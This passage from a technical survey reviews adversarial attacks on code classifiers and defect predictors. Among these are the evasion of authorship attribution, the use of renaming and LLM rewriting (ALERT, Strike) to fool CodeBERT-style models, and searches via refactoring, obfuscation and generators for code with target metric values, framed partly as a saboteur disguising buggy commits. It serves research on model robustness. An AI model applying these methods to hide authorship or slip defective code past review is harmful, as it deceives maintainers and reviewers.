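Authorship attribution identifies a program's writer from habits in the code. Quiring and colleagues collected C++ solutions to the same eight problems from each of 204 contestants in the 2017 Google Code Jam, a programming contest. They rebuilt two attribution methods that turn each file into a vector of extracted features. Caliskan and colleagues' random forest uses features of the vocabulary and the syntax tree, and it identified the right author 90.4 percent of the time. Abuhamad and colleagues' recurrent neural network uses vocabulary alone and was right 88.4 percent of the time.

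The attacker can submit source files and see the scores, but doesn't know the features or the learning algorithm. Quiring and colleagues gave the attack 36 transformations in five families:

| Family | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control flow | 5 | Turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop |
| Declarations | 14 | Widen a variable's type from `int` to `long` |
| Library calls | 9 | Print with `printf` instead of `cout` |
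| Templates | 4 | Adopt variable names that the imitated programmer uses |
| Miscellaneous | 4 | Add or remove braces around the body of a loop |

They put robustness to preprocessing into practice by excluding changes to indentation and spacing, which would have made the attack easier but which any formatter undoes. A classifier trained only on layout identified 27.5 percent of the programmers, but only 4.5 percent after a formatting tool had processed the files.

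Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in game-playing programs, chooses the transformations. The root of the tree is the original file, and each branch is one transformation. The search picks a node that looks promising or that it has seldom visited, tries sequences of up to five further transformations from there, and submits each resulting program to the classifier. It passes the scores back up the tree to guide later rounds. After a set number of rounds, it commits to whichever first transformation has the best average score, then repeats the process from the new program. A simpler method that always takes the best single step would often stall, because one transformation may not change the scores at all.

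When the aim was to make the classifier name anyone but the real author, the attack succeeded in 99 percent of cases against both methods. Imitating a particular person was harder. Among 20 randomly chosen programmers, an attacker with two sample files by the person to be imitated succeeded in 77.3 percent of attempts against the random forest and 81.3 percent against the neural network. Without the samples, the rates fell to 71.2 and 69.1 percent. An attacker who could not query the random forest, and practiced on a substitute trained on other files, still succeeded in 52 percent of attempts.

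In most cases, avoiding attribution took fewer than five added, deleted or changed lines, in files that averaged 74 lines. Yet for most programs the attack altered about half of the random forest's features, partly because a weighting scheme spread each change over many of them. Nobody chose those feature changes individually. An attack that edited the feature vector directly and altered as few features as possible would probably never have produced such a vector, although a programmer could produce it in a minute.

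Quiring and colleagues ran every altered program on the contest's test file, and the output always matched that of the original. Such tests cannot prove that two programs behave the same on every input. For example, one transformation replaces a text string of any length with an array of 1,000 characters, which works only if the input fits.

To check plausibility, Quiring and colleagues showed 15 students and professionals nine files each. Three were unmodified references, and the attack had modified three of the other six. The participants sorted those six correctly 60 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing, and the researchers conclude that the changes are hard to spot. But 60 percent is 54 of 90 answers, and 90 answers are too few to tell whether people were guessing or had a slight ability to recognize the edits. The study also didn't test people reviewing a colleague's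 commit with the project's earlier code at hand, who might more easily notice a sudden switch from `cout` to `printf`.

### From renaming to rewriting

Other researchers turned to neural networks that take the code itself, its names and symbols, as input. This makes the optimization easier, though a name still cannot change by a small amount. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2019) points out that differentiating with respect to such an input gives a gradient of zeros. Its attack, DAMP, represents a variable's name as a list with a 1 for that name and a 0 for every other name in the vocabulary. DAMP treats the entries as if they could vary continuously, computes a gradient, and tries the name whose entry has the most favorable gradient.

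Besides renaming variables, DAMP inserts unused ones. Yefet and colleagues chose these two edits because both are safe to make without analyzing the program. In one sorting routine, renaming the variable `array` to `ttypes` made a model that suggests names for routines answer "contains" instead of "sort". Across three kinds of neural network, DAMP forced a chosen wrong answer in up to 89 percent of cases and any wrong answer in up to 94 percent. DAMP needs gradients from the model or from a similar one.

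Renaming a variable to something like `ttypes` can preserve what a program does and still look odd to a reviewer. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) therefore requires natural names. It cites a finding that 21.7 percent of patches in Eclipse and Mozilla projects were rejected for bad names or broken coding conventions. Its attack, ALERT, uses a language model of code to generate names that suit the context, and needs only the outputs of the model it attacks. Where an older attack renamed `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, ALERT chose `queue`. People rated the naturalness of ALERT's examples at 3.95 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.18 for the older method. Against CodeBERT, a widely used model of code, ALERT succeeded on 53.6 percent of vulnerability predictions and 27.8 percent of clone decisions.

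*Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents Strike, an attack that goes beyond renaming. Strike divides the program into blocks and has a large language model rewrite them, first inserting one to four harmless lines, then replacing loops and conditions with equivalent forms, and finally reordering independent statements. It discards rewrites that do not parse, keeps those most similar to the original block, and combines them as long as the victim model's score improves. If the prediction still has not changed, it renames variables and functions. Averaged over three models, Strike succeeded on 35.5 percent of clone decisions, compared with 24.6 percent for CODA, the best of four earlier attacks.

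Strike averaged 98.5 percent on vulnerability detection, but the three models were easy to fool because they were right only 64 to 65 percent of the time before any attack. Strike did about as well against two newer models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, but their accuracy before the attack was also low, at 61 to 62 percent.

The evidence that the edits preserve behavior is stronger than in the earlier studies, at least for one task. Duan and colleagues apply static checks to every final program and count an attack as successful only if the program passes. For the vulnerability data, which come from the Juliet suite of C test programs, they also compiled and ran the original and altered versions. These runs gave a reliable verdict in about 88 percent of cases. In more than 98 percent of those, vulnerable code still failed in the same way and benign code still produced the same output.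 When they counted only attacks that passed this test, the success rate remained between 96.4 and 97.6 percent. They do not claim formal equivalence, and they could not run the clone detection code because the fragments are not complete programs.

All three attacks target models that take names as input, which metric-based models do not. Giving a variable in `count_late` a new name throughout, or reordering the function's statements, does not change its length, complexity or Halstead volume. ALERT therefore cannot affect a classifier that uses only these metrics. Strike's inserted lines and rewritten loops can, but its success came mainly from renaming. Averaged over the three tasks, its success rate against CodeBERT was 77.0 percent with every kind of edit, 63.0 percent with renaming alone, and 28.9 percent without renaming.

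## Whether the precedent of computer vision carries over

Researchers who alter metric rows can point to computer vision, where attacks in "feature space" are an established topic. Awal and colleagues cite three papers to show that such attacks exist in vision, and add that the area is largely unexplored in software analytics. They use the precedent to point out a research gap and do not claim that it makes an altered row realistic. But a reader could easily infer that it does, so the three papers' methods are worth checking.

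*Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2020) changes the style of an image, such as its colors or the sharpness of its outlines. *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues, 2019) makes one photograph resemble another inside a neural network, so that the result also fools other networks. The remaining paper, *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021), attacks models of credit applications, botnet traffic, malware and phishing addresses. It leaves out images because they have no constraints of the kind it studies.

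| Work | Data | What the attack adjusts | What the classifier receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Images | Statistics of a network's internal values | An image |
| Inkawhich and colleagues | Images | Pixels | An image |
| Simonetto and colleagues | Tables | A row, under rules | A row |
| Awal and colleagues | Software metrics | A row | A row |

In their paper on tables, Simonetto and colleagues introduced C-PGD and MoEvA2, two of the constrained attacks that the CaFA study later tested. They also warned that blindly applying image attacks would distort the assessment of a model's robustness. When they applied PGD, the standard image attack, to a neural network for botnet traffic, it fooled the network every time, but none of the altered rows obeyed the rules of network traffic. On credit applications it succeeded 22.2 percent of the time, again without a single valid row. In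 the credit data, the monthly installment is calculated from the amount, the interest rate and the term, so changing the rate alone makes the installment wrong. MoEvA2 obeyed the rules and still fooled the two networks in 97.5 and 100 percent of cases. The paper is therefore evidence for constrained perturbation and against altering rows freely.

### Two meanings of feature space

In vision, "feature space" can mean the space of pixel values. A color photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel. The list is both the image and the classifier's input, so the feature mapping φ does nothing except perhaps rescale the numbers. If an attacker raises the red value of one pixel from 120 to 130, the other 3,071 numbers stay the same and the file still opens as a photograph. Even 3,072 random numbers make an image, though it would look like static.

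Changing ndev from 4 to 14 in the sample commit's row does not change the commit, and the script would still return 4 for it. The value 14 would be correct only if ten more developers had previously worked on the commit's four files. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes the same contrast for malware, where the attacker still needs a file that has the desired features, runs, and does the same damage.

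The term can also refer to a network's activations, the numbers that each layer computes from those of the layer before. Let f_L(I) denote the activations of image I at layer L. This feature mapping is differentiable, so the chain rule gives gradients with respect to the pixels. An attacker who submits an image cannot set the activations directly, because the network computes them. Xu and colleagues note that this feature space "is not exposed to attackers" and call mapping features back to pixels a prominent challenge.

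Metrics are like pixels in that they are the classifier's input, and like activations in that they are computed from something else. These similarities probably make the analogy attractive, but metrics lack the properties that make attacks on pixels and activations work. A row of metrics is not the code itself, and no gradient leads from it back to the code.

### Matching activations by changing pixels

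Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label an image of a dog as a plane but cannot inspect the classifier. The attacker trains a substitute network on similar data and hopes that images which fool the substitute will also fool the target, which is called transfer. Inkawhich and colleagues reason that different networks learn similar intermediate features. If so, a dog image altered to produce a plane's features in one network should produce them in another.

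Their Activation Attack takes a photograph of a plane, I_t, and measures how far the current image I is from it at layer L:

J = ‖f_L(I_t) − f_L(I)‖₂.

It then computes the gradient of J with respect to the pixels, adds it to a running total m, and moves every pixel value a small step α in the direction that lowers J:

m ← m + ∇J / ‖∇J‖₁,

I ← Clip(I − α · sign(m), 0, 1).

The running total smooths out erratic gradients, and clipping keeps the values between 0 and 1. After ten steps, no value has changed by more than 0.07, or about 18 levels on the 0-255 brightness scale of an ordinary image file.

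The table gives the results for a DenseNet-121 substitute and a ResNet-50 target, two well-known image networks. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet has far more classes. The earlier attack, which directly tries to change the substitute's prediction, won a 2017 competition.

| Images | Attack | Any wrong label (%) | Chosen wrong label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Earlier attack | 84.1 | 42.5 |
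| CIFAR-10 | Activation Attack | 91.5 | 75.1 |
| ImageNet | Earlier attack | 47.8 | 2.3 |
| ImageNet | Activation Attack | 80.6 | 2.6 |

On CIFAR-10, matching activations greatly improved the attacker's chance of getting the chosen label. On ImageNet, it caused many more errors but almost never produced the chosen label. Inkawhich and colleagues attribute this to the ImageNet networks, which misclassified about a quarter of ordinary images and had less in common with each other. The figures for the Activation Attack are for whichever layer worked best, which somewhat overstates its success. However, results varied across layers in much the same way for different target networks, so an attacker could find a good layer by testing the attack on other models.

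Despite the paper's title, this is a problem-space attack with a goal stated in feature space. Each round edits the image, and the network then recomputes the activations. Inkawhich and colleagues acknowledge that they must assume small pixel changes can bring the activations close enough to the plane's, and they test this assumption by measuring how often the attack succeeds. An experiment that overwrites metrics does not test whether changes to the code could produce the new values.

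*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) had already examined when a change r to the input carries over to a model with richer features. For the simple models it analyzes, the change carries over if it moves the features φ in roughly the intended direction, φ(x + r) ≈ φ(x) + r_φ, where r_φ is the intended shift. Pierazzi and colleagues would call the difference between the two sides a side effect. In vision, then, the link between input space and feature space has to be established.

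### Changing activations and decoding the result

Xu and colleagues do change activations directly, and this makes their attack the closest precedent for changing metrics. They begin by passing the image through the first layers of a trained network, the encoder. The output is a stack of grids called channels. They treat the pattern within a channel as the content of the image, and its mean and spread as the style. For a channel B with mean μ, the attack computes

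B′ = s(B − μ) + tμ,

with s and t between about 0.67 and 1.5 in the standard setting. This preserves the pattern but changes its strength and level.

A second network, the decoder, turns the altered activations back into an image. Xu and colleagues train it on pairs of images from the same class, so it learns to combine the content of one with the style of the other. The attack then searches for values of s and t that make the target misclassify the decoded image.

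Their formal definition of a feature-space attack includes this return path. With encoder f, decoder f⁻¹, and a change a to the activations, the attacker maximizes

L(f⁻¹(a(f(x))), y).

The decoder must also be faithful, meaning that re-encoding the decoded image must produce activations that are on average close to the intended ones. For metrics, f would extract the row, a would alter it, and f⁻¹ would turn the altered row into code. The attack on metric rows has no f⁻¹. One could treat pixel attacks as a special case of the definition in which f and f⁻¹ do nothing, but treating metric rows the same way presupposes that the row is the object under attack, which is the point in dispute.

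The style attack works well against defenses designed for pixel changes. One CIFAR-10 model, trained to resist such changes, classified 77.8 percent of ordinary images correctly. PGD lowered its accuracy to 41.4 percent and the style attack to 7.1 percent. When Xu and colleagues decoded images without changing their style, accuracy was 77.4 percent, so the decoder itself did not cause the errors.

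Xu and colleagues also tested whether people could tell the altered images from the originals. They showed 110 participants pairs of images for three seconds each and asked them to pick the realistic one. Participants chose the altered image 41.9 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean they could not tell the two apart. Xu and colleagues call the attack largely imperceptible, but the result suggests that people noticed some of the changes.

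A preliminary experiment on defenses is a reason for caution about carrying results from one space to another. Training a model on PGD examples reduced the success of PGD by 55 percent, and training on style examples reduced the success of the style attack by 27 percent, but neither kind of training protected against the other attack.

Researchers have developed both approaches further. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes successors to the Activation Attack that replace the single target photograph with a statistical model of the whole class's features. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) makes adversarial examples through the latent spaces of generative models, the compressed representations that these models turn into images.

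### From the image file to the camera

Computer vision also has a gap between the values an attack computes and the inputs an attacker can supply. Even in an image file, each pixel value must be a whole number from 0 to 255, so an attacker has to round the fractional values that a gradient produces. The gap is wider when the classifier gets its input from a camera, as a face-recognition system at a door does, because the attacker cannot submit an edited file.

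Pierazzi and colleagues include one such attack in their comparison of domains, in which the attacker wears eyeglass frames printed with an adversarial pattern. The pattern can use only printable colors and must still work when the head turns. Its colors must change smoothly enough for the frames to look genuine, and other people must still recognize the wearer. The attack still fails under certain lighting conditions and at certain camera distances. A researcher who changed only the pixels of a stored portrait would test none of these conditions and would face the same objection as one who changes only metrics.

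The comparison lists the side effects of the printed frames as zero because it treats the printed image itself as a set of pixels. Zero seems too low. If φ includes the camera, then shadows, blur and the angle of the head all change pixel values in ways the attacker did not choose. Physical attacks on images would then have side effects, as edits to code do.

The gap between a digital image and a photograph of its print still differs in kind from the gap between a row of metrics and a code change. Light and angle change a photograph gradually, so an attacker can simulate many conditions and look for a pattern that works in most of them. If the first print fails, a slightly different one may succeed. But no code change can touch four files in fifteen directories. The nearest possible row has four directories, and the model may classify it quite differently.

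Whether an attack is real also depends on what the attacker can submit. A website that classifies uploaded photographs accepts any pixel values the user chooses, so a digital attack on it is real. A defect predictor that runs when a programmer submits a commit uses its own script to compute the metrics from that commit, so the programmer cannot set them directly.

### How far the analogy holds

The comparison with pixels holds for a metric such as lines added, which an edit can raise without changing the other metrics, as the sufficiency theorem requires. It does not hold for a whole row of linked metrics.

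The comparison with activations supports a different kind of experiment, which uses metrics to guide a search for modified code. An attacker could pick a commit that the model rates clean, then edit a buggy commit, recomputing its metrics after each edit, until they approach those of the clean one. This would be a software version of the Activation Attack that uses trial and error instead of the gradient.

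Awal and colleagues write that adversarial examples in software differ fundamentally from those in vision, but they mean a difference in visibility. Vision researchers judge visibility on the image, not on the activations. Xu and colleagues found that their attack changed activations about as much as PGD did but changed the pixels far more, so the size of a change in features is a poor guide to the size of the change in the object. On the mobile-app data, the most important metric for the decision tree was ndev, the number of developers who had worked on a file. Changing ndev alone is the smallest possible perturbation by ℓ₀, yet a programmer cannot change who worked on a file in the past.

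## How code can be found for a wanted set of metric values

The usual way to find code for a target row is a search, which edits the code, extracts the metrics again and decides whether to keep the edit. The function `count_late` is small enough to search by hand. Its earlier target row raised the complexity from 4 to 5 and left everything else unchanged. The inserted check missed that row, but this version reaches it exactly:

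```python
def count_late(days, limit):
    late = 0
    for d in days:
        if 0 > d:
            continue
        if d > limit and days:
            late += 1
    return late
```

The extra test `and days` adds a decision but never affects the result, because the list `days` has at least one entry whenever the loop body runs. The test also adds two symbols, one of which, `and`, is new to the function. Shortening the assignment to `late += 1` removes two symbols. Writing `0 > d` instead of `d < 0` removes the only `<`, which brings the number of distinct symbols back to 16. The table lists the three edits in order, with the straight-line distance from the target in the last column.

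| Version | Lines | Complexity | N | Volume | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 4 | 26 | 104.0 | 1.0 |
| Add `and days` | 8 | 5 | 28 | 114.4 | 10.6 |
| Shorten to `late += 1` | 8 | 5 | 26 | 106.3 | 2.3 |
| Write `0 > d` | 8 | 5 | 26 | 104.0 | 0.0 |

The original is at distance 1 from the target, and each of the three edits increases that distance when made alone. A search that accepts only improvements would therefore reject all three and get no closer to the target. Rescaling the metrics might fix this case, but similar ones are common in code. Quiring and colleagues' tree search looks several transformations ahead for the same reason.

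### Refactoring with metrics as the guide

Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does, for example by moving a method from one class to another. In search-based refactoring, a tool tries such steps automatically and keeps those that improve chosen metrics, usually to get a better design. *Experimental Assessment of Software Metrics Using Automated Refactoring* (Ó Cinnéide, Tratt and colleagues, 2012) used the technique to study the metrics themselves.

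The refactoring tool Code-Imp picks a class at random, then one of 14 types of refactoring, then one legal way to apply that type to the class. It makes the change and measures the program again. It keeps the change if the fitness function has improved and undoes it otherwise. If the fitness function were the distance to a target row of metric values, the same loop would search for code with those values.

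Ó Cinnéide and colleagues chose five metrics of cohesion, which is how closely the methods of a class belong together, and accepted any refactoring that improved at least one of them. They ran the search on eight Java systems for up to five days each and obtained 3,453 refactorings.

All five metrics are meant to measure the same property, but they disagreed in 55 percent of cases. The same refactoring can move two of them in opposite directions. Tight Class Cohesion (TCC) is the share of method pairs that use at least one field in common. Class Cohesion (CC) is the average, over all pairs, of the number of fields both methods use divided by the number that either uses. For example, a class might have three methods that use the fields {a, b, c}, {c, d, e} and {a, b}. Two of the three pairs share a field, so TCC is 0.67, and CC is (1/5 + 2/3 + 0)/3, or about 0.29. If a refactoring moves the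 last method into a subclass, the remaining pair shares one field out of five, so TCC rises to 1 and CC falls to 0.2.

In the experiment, CC improved in 56 percent of the refactorings and got worse in 44 percent. LCOM5, another of the five metrics, improved as often as it got worse. These refactorings had already been selected for improving at least one metric. Ó Cinnéide and colleagues expected most random refactorings to make all the metrics worse, so an attacker who wants two metrics to improve together would have to discard many candidates.

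The number of available refactorings also varied widely between programs. Code-Imp found 1,007 for the graphics program JHotDraw but only 13 for JRDF, which is nearly as large. Most of Code-Imp's refactorings involve inheritance, and 86 percent of JHotDraw's classes are subclasses, compared with 6 percent of JRDF's. With a given set of edits, the same change in metrics may therefore be possible in one program but not in another of the same size. A tool that could also split and merge methods, unlike Code-Imp, would probably have found more refactorings in JRDF.

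Peng and Menzies (2020), in *Defect Reduction Planning (using TimeLIME)*, list the effects of 16 common refactorings on 20 metrics of Java classes, based on ten trials of each refactoring on randomly chosen code. Every refactoring changed at least two metrics. Hiding a method and hiding a delegate changed only two, while extracting a class changed as many as twelve. Extracting a method always lowered the average complexity and raised the number of methods, but it raised the number of lines in only some trials.

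These measurements are evidence against the assumption in Pierazzi and colleagues' sufficiency proof that, for each feature, some transformation changes only that feature. They do not rule out combining edits so that one cancels the side effects of another, as the three edits to `count_late` do.

### Raising complexity on purpose

Refactoring tools mostly try to make code simpler. Obfuscation makes it harder to understand, while the program continues to do what its users expect. Collberg, Thomborson and Low, in *A Taxonomy of Obfuscating Transformations*, recommended it for software such as Java programs, whose compiled form is easy to turn back into readable source. They needed a measure of how much harder a transformation makes the code to read, and they took one from software metrics. As *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria* (2025) recounts, in 1997 they defined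 the potency of a transformation T on a program z as

potency = M(T(z)) / M(z),

where M is a complexity metric, such as cyclomatic complexity or Halstead's program length N. The check inserted into `count_late` earlier has a potency of 5/4 = 1.25 by complexity and 33/26, about 1.27, by length. The three edits above have the same potency by complexity but a potency of exactly 1 by length.

An obfuscator is therefore a ready-made collection of edits that raise metrics and are supposed to preserve behavior. *A large study on the effect of code obfuscation* (Ceccato, Capiluppi and colleagues, 2014) tested 44 obfuscations from three tools on 18 Java applications with 4 million lines in total, using ten metrics of modularity, size and complexity. One obfuscation inserts conditions that are always true because of an algebraic identity. Others split a class in two or merge a class's public static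 methods that take the same parameters into one large method.

Some obfuscations changed the metrics substantially, but their effect varied by metric. Ceccato and colleagues describe obfuscation as refactoring in reverse and argue that obfuscators should raise the metrics that refactoring tools lower. A search for code with the wanted metric values can therefore use obfuscators to raise metrics and refactoring tools to lower them.

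Ceccato and colleagues measured one obfuscation at a time, so their results show how much each one changes the metrics, but not which rows of metric values a sequence of them could reach. They mention 2004 work by Heffner and Collberg, who looked for the sequence that adds the most complexity for the least loss of speed. Their method searches over real code with a metric in its objective, but it maximizes the metric instead of aiming for a set value.

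However, a reviewer is likely to question obfuscated code in a commit even if the classifier does not flag it, because obfuscation is meant to confuse readers. Obfuscation can also change the program's behavior. Ceccato and colleagues warn that obfuscating code that uses reflection, where a program inspects its own classes and methods while running, can break the application.

### Generating a program for a given vector

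Compiler researchers have worked on the inverse feature-mapping problem more directly. They train models to predict, for instance, whether a program will run faster on a computer's main processor or its graphics processor. Like defect predictors, these models take numbers extracted from the code as input. Large parts of the feature space contain no training programs, so the researchers want to produce programs whose feature values fall in those gaps.

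Tsimpourlas, Petoumenos and colleagues (2022), in *BenchPress*, built a generator for this purpose. It contains a small language model that fills gaps in code by looking at the text on both sides. Tsimpourlas and colleagues trained it on functions from GitHub written in OpenCL, a language for graphics processors and similar hardware. The search proceeds as follows:

1. The model fills in an empty function many times.
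2. BenchPress discards the results that do not compile and measures how far each of the others is from the target vector.
3. It keeps the closest candidates, but replaces each with a randomly chosen one with a probability of 15 percent. This reduces the risk of getting stuck.
4. It cuts a new gap of random length into each surviving function, and the model fills it.
5. The last three steps repeat until a candidate matches the target exactly or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

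The targets were vectors from Rodinia, a suite of test programs written by experts. Tsimpourlas and colleagues left out targets that a short program from GitHub already matched, and tried three sets of features.

| Feature set | What it describes | Features | Targets | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grewe and colleagues | Operations in the source code | 8 | 22 | 14 |
| InstCount | Compiled instructions | 70 | 52 | 2 |
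| Autophase | Compiled instructions and structure | 56 | 36 | 2 |

With eight features, BenchPress matched nearly two thirds of the targets, and two of the others were only one instruction short. One of its exact matches shows that very different programs can have the same eight values in practice. It was 421 symbols long, while the GitHub program it matched had 798.

Exact matches were rare with the larger feature sets. Tsimpourlas and colleagues attribute this to the compiler, which applies basic optimizations before the extractor counts anything. If BenchPress adds a pointless operation to raise a count, the compiler may delete it. Pierazzi and colleagues' robustness to preprocessing concerns the same problem. But the larger feature sets also have at least seven times as many values to match, and the experiment does not separate the two causes. Source-level software metrics avoid the compiler's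 optimizations, so a model with a few such metrics is probably closer to the easier case of a small feature set.

Length was another limit, because BenchPress can generate at most 768 symbols and one Rodinia target came from a program of 5,200. The search moved steadily towards that target until it reached the maximum length, and then could only exchange one kind of instruction for another. Each search took between a few seconds and an hour.

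Editing existing programs sometimes worked better than writing new ones. When Tsimpourlas and colleagues applied automatic mutations to GitHub code, the mutated code came closer to the target than BenchPress's code did for 18 of the 52 InstCount targets and 8 of the 36 Autophase targets. An attacker also starts from existing code, although these mutations did not have to preserve what the code did.

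BenchPress has no such requirement either. A training program can compute anything, as long as it has the right vector. An attacker who needs a version of `count_late` with a complexity of 5 cannot use a function that has this complexity but sorts names. For an attack, the search would need to run behavioral tests on every candidate, which would eliminate many of the current matches. The 14 matches out of 22 therefore show that code with a given row can often be found, but they are much weaker evidence that a particular program can be edited to have that row.

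A later version gives the language model the target as well as the surrounding code, so the search no longer has to select from code written at random. *BenchDirect* (Tsimpourlas, Petoumenos and colleagues, 2023) reports that this version is up to 36 percent more accurate than the original at hitting the Rodinia features, 1.8 times as likely to match them exactly, and up to 72 percent faster. Multiplying 2 matches out of 52 by 1.8 would still leave most targets unmatched. Human judges labeled the output of both generators as human-written as often as they did real GitHub code. Tsimpourlas's thesis, *Deep Language Models for Software Testing and Optimisation* (2023), attributes BenchPress's slowness to the thousands of random attempts it needs to produce a few useful ones.

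BenchPress's language model has only two hidden layers, so these results are weak evidence of what current models could do. Strike, the attack by Duan and colleagues, already uses a large language model, but it uses the victim model's score to guide its search. If it used the distance from a target row instead, it would search for code with the wanted metric values. The extractor would still have to measure every rewrite, because a model that writes fluent code may well miscount the operators in that code.

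### Planning changes that reduce defects

In defect-reduction planning, a planner works out which of a file's metrics a developer should change so that a model no longer rates the file defective. A saboteur who wants a buggy commit to look clean has the same mathematical problem, but the planner hopes that changing the metrics will also remove the bug. If a developer follows the plan and leaves the bug in place, the changed file is an adversarial example.

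Peng and Menzies observe that a plan is useful only if programmers can apply it without causing other changes that cancel its benefit. These conditions correspond to realisability and side effects in the attack literature. Several older planners ignore both. A 2010 method by Alves and colleagues, as Peng and Menzies implement it, finds the metrics associated with defects and recommends lowering each one that exceeds a threshold, typically the value below which 70 percent of the code lies. It treats each metric separately, as if a developer could lower it directly without affecting the others.

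The explanation tool LIME can also produce plans for moving metric values out of their current range when those values push a file's prediction towards "defective". These plans tend to change many metrics at once, in combinations that have never occurred in the project. Peng and Menzies' method, TimeLIME, adds two restrictions drawn from the project's history.

The first limits which metrics a plan may change. TimeLIME compares two releases and calculates

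g = (M₁ − M₂) / S

for each metric, where M₁ and M₂ are its averages in the two releases and S is their pooled standard deviation. By default, only the five metrics that moved most may change, out of 20. The formula has a weakness. If a metric rises in half of the files and falls equally in the other half, g is close to zero even though developers change that metric all the time.

TimeLIME then checks the proposed combination against the record of past changes. If developers have made exactly those changes before, it recommends them. If not, it tries other combinations, and if all of them fail, it tries again with one fewer metric.

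Peng and Menzies evaluated the plans on eight open-source Java projects, in nine trials of three consecutive releases each. They trained the planner on the earlier releases and compared its recommendations with what developers had done by the last one. The median overlap was 80 percent. They also weighted the fall in each file's bug count by the overlap, and TimeLIME did best on this measure in eight of the nine trials.

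The overlap also counts metrics that both the plan and the developers left alone, so a high score is less impressive than it seems. In Peng and Menzies' own worked example, the plan and the developers agree on two of four metrics, one of which neither changed. If a plan changes five of 20 metrics and the developers leave the other 15 alone, the score is at least 75 percent even if they follow none of the recommended changes. This favors short plans over LIME's long ones. Peng and Menzies also say that the test shows a historical association and does not prove that following a plan reduces defects.

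Even so, the idea behind TimeLIME could improve constrained attacks. CaFA mines its rules from rows, whereas TimeLIME uses changes between rows, which better indicate what an edit can produce from a given starting point. But a past change in five metrics does not prove that an attacker could make the same change. Developers add features and fix bugs between releases, so the change may have depended on new behavior that an attacker is not free to introduce.

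### Letting explanations choose the edit

Awal and colleagues use explanation tools to choose which metrics to overwrite. An attacker can also use such tools to choose which piece of code to edit. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Explainer-guided Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Binary Code Similarity Detection Models*, for models that predict whether two compiled functions do the same thing. Analysts use such models to find known vulnerabilities and plagiarized code. The attacker wants the model to rate a function as similar to an unrelated one, such as a harmless function that the analyst trusts.

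Chen and colleagues adapt LIME for models that read a function as a sequence of instructions. They make the varied copies that LIME needs by randomly replacing some of the function's features with those of an instruction that does nothing. If several features come from one instruction, the attack adds up the absolute values of their LIME weights to measure that instruction's importance. It then applies edits that preserve behavior at the most important instructions, queries the model again and repeats the process. When there are several functions to imitate, the next explanation concerns the one that the altered function resembles least.

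Choosing instructions this way was up to 12.71 times faster than the older approach of removing each one in turn to see how the score changed. Chen and colleagues tested functions from eight software projects, compiled with four settings, and report higher success rates than earlier attacks in almost all scenarios. Their attacker needs to know the model's general type and which features it extracts, and may query it any number of times.

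The attack can use any row that produces the desired prediction, rather than a specific target row, and it checks the model's output to see whether an edit has helped. This search is much easier than BenchPress's, where a vector that is off by one instruction counts as a miss.

*Adversarial Attacks against Binary Similarity Systems* (Capozzi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2023) had already shown that such a search can work without explanations. The basic attack adds instructions one at a time inside branches that never run. At each step, it tries every available combination of position and instruction and usually keeps the one that most improves the score, but occasionally takes a worse one to avoid getting stuck. Trying every possible instruction would take too long, because modern Intel and AMD processors have 3,684 instruction variants. An improved version therefore concentrates on instructions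 similar to those that have already helped.

The table shows the percentage of functions for which Capozzi and colleagues' best attack on each model succeeded.

| Model | Made to resemble a chosen function | Made to differ from its original |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 36.6 | 53.9 |
| GMN | 59.7 | 93.8 |
| SAFE | 83.4 | 90.6 |

Gemini is the closest of the three to a metric-based model. Its input is the connections between a function's blocks and eight numbers for each block, including counts of arithmetic instructions and constants. Capozzi and colleagues note that renaming registers or reordering instructions within a block has little effect on models that rely on such counts. Gemini was also the hardest to fool, but the models differ in too many other ways to attribute this to the counts alone. Capozzi and colleagues did not disguise the conditions that keep their dead branches from running,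 so a tool that removes unreachable code might undo the attack.

An attacker could apply Chen and colleagues' method to a defect predictor for Java classes, using refactorings instead of instruction edits. If LIME identified average complexity as the main reason for a "defective" rating, the attacker could extract a method, which lowered that metric in all ten trials that Peng and Menzies report. The attacker would then measure the class again to check whether the increase in methods had cancelled the gain.

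## What validity means when no code has been changed

Researchers who alter tables usually call the altered rows valid, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Awal and colleagues discard any change that would make a metric negative, and say this keeps the rows valid and within the distribution of the data. Mathov, Levy and colleagues (2020), in *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal*, also want an attack to preserve the correlations between columns. According to *Feature Importance Guided Attack* (2021), Mathov and colleagues further require the attacker to leave alone any data that nobody could modify in practice.

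"Valid" can make at least five separate claims about an altered row. The table shows how far researchers check them when they change metrics freely, change metrics under constraints, or edit the code.

| Claim | Metrics changed freely | Metrics changed under constraints | Code edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| In range: each metric can take its new value | In part | Yes | True by construction |
| Consistent: the values can occur together | No | As far as the rules go | True by construction |
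| Realisable: a permitted edit of the original code would produce the row | No | No | True if the edit is permitted |
| Label unchanged: the true answer is still the same | Assumed | Usually assumed | Sometimes, by testing the program's behavior |
| Within reach: the attacker is able to make the change | Assumed | In part, by fixing some columns | In part, by limiting the edits |

The first three claims are nested, because every realisable row is consistent and every consistent row is in range. The claims about the label and the attacker are independent of them. Suppose a programmer raises the lines added in the sample commit from 25 to 8,402. If the extractor counts comments, the programmer can do this by adding 8,377 comment lines, which leave the commit exactly as buggy as before. The programmer could also add 8,377 lines of new logic to the same four files, which would almost certainly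 introduce a bug. The programmer can make either commit, and both have the same row, but they may well have different labels, so nobody can work out the true label from the row alone.

### The label of a commit that does not exist

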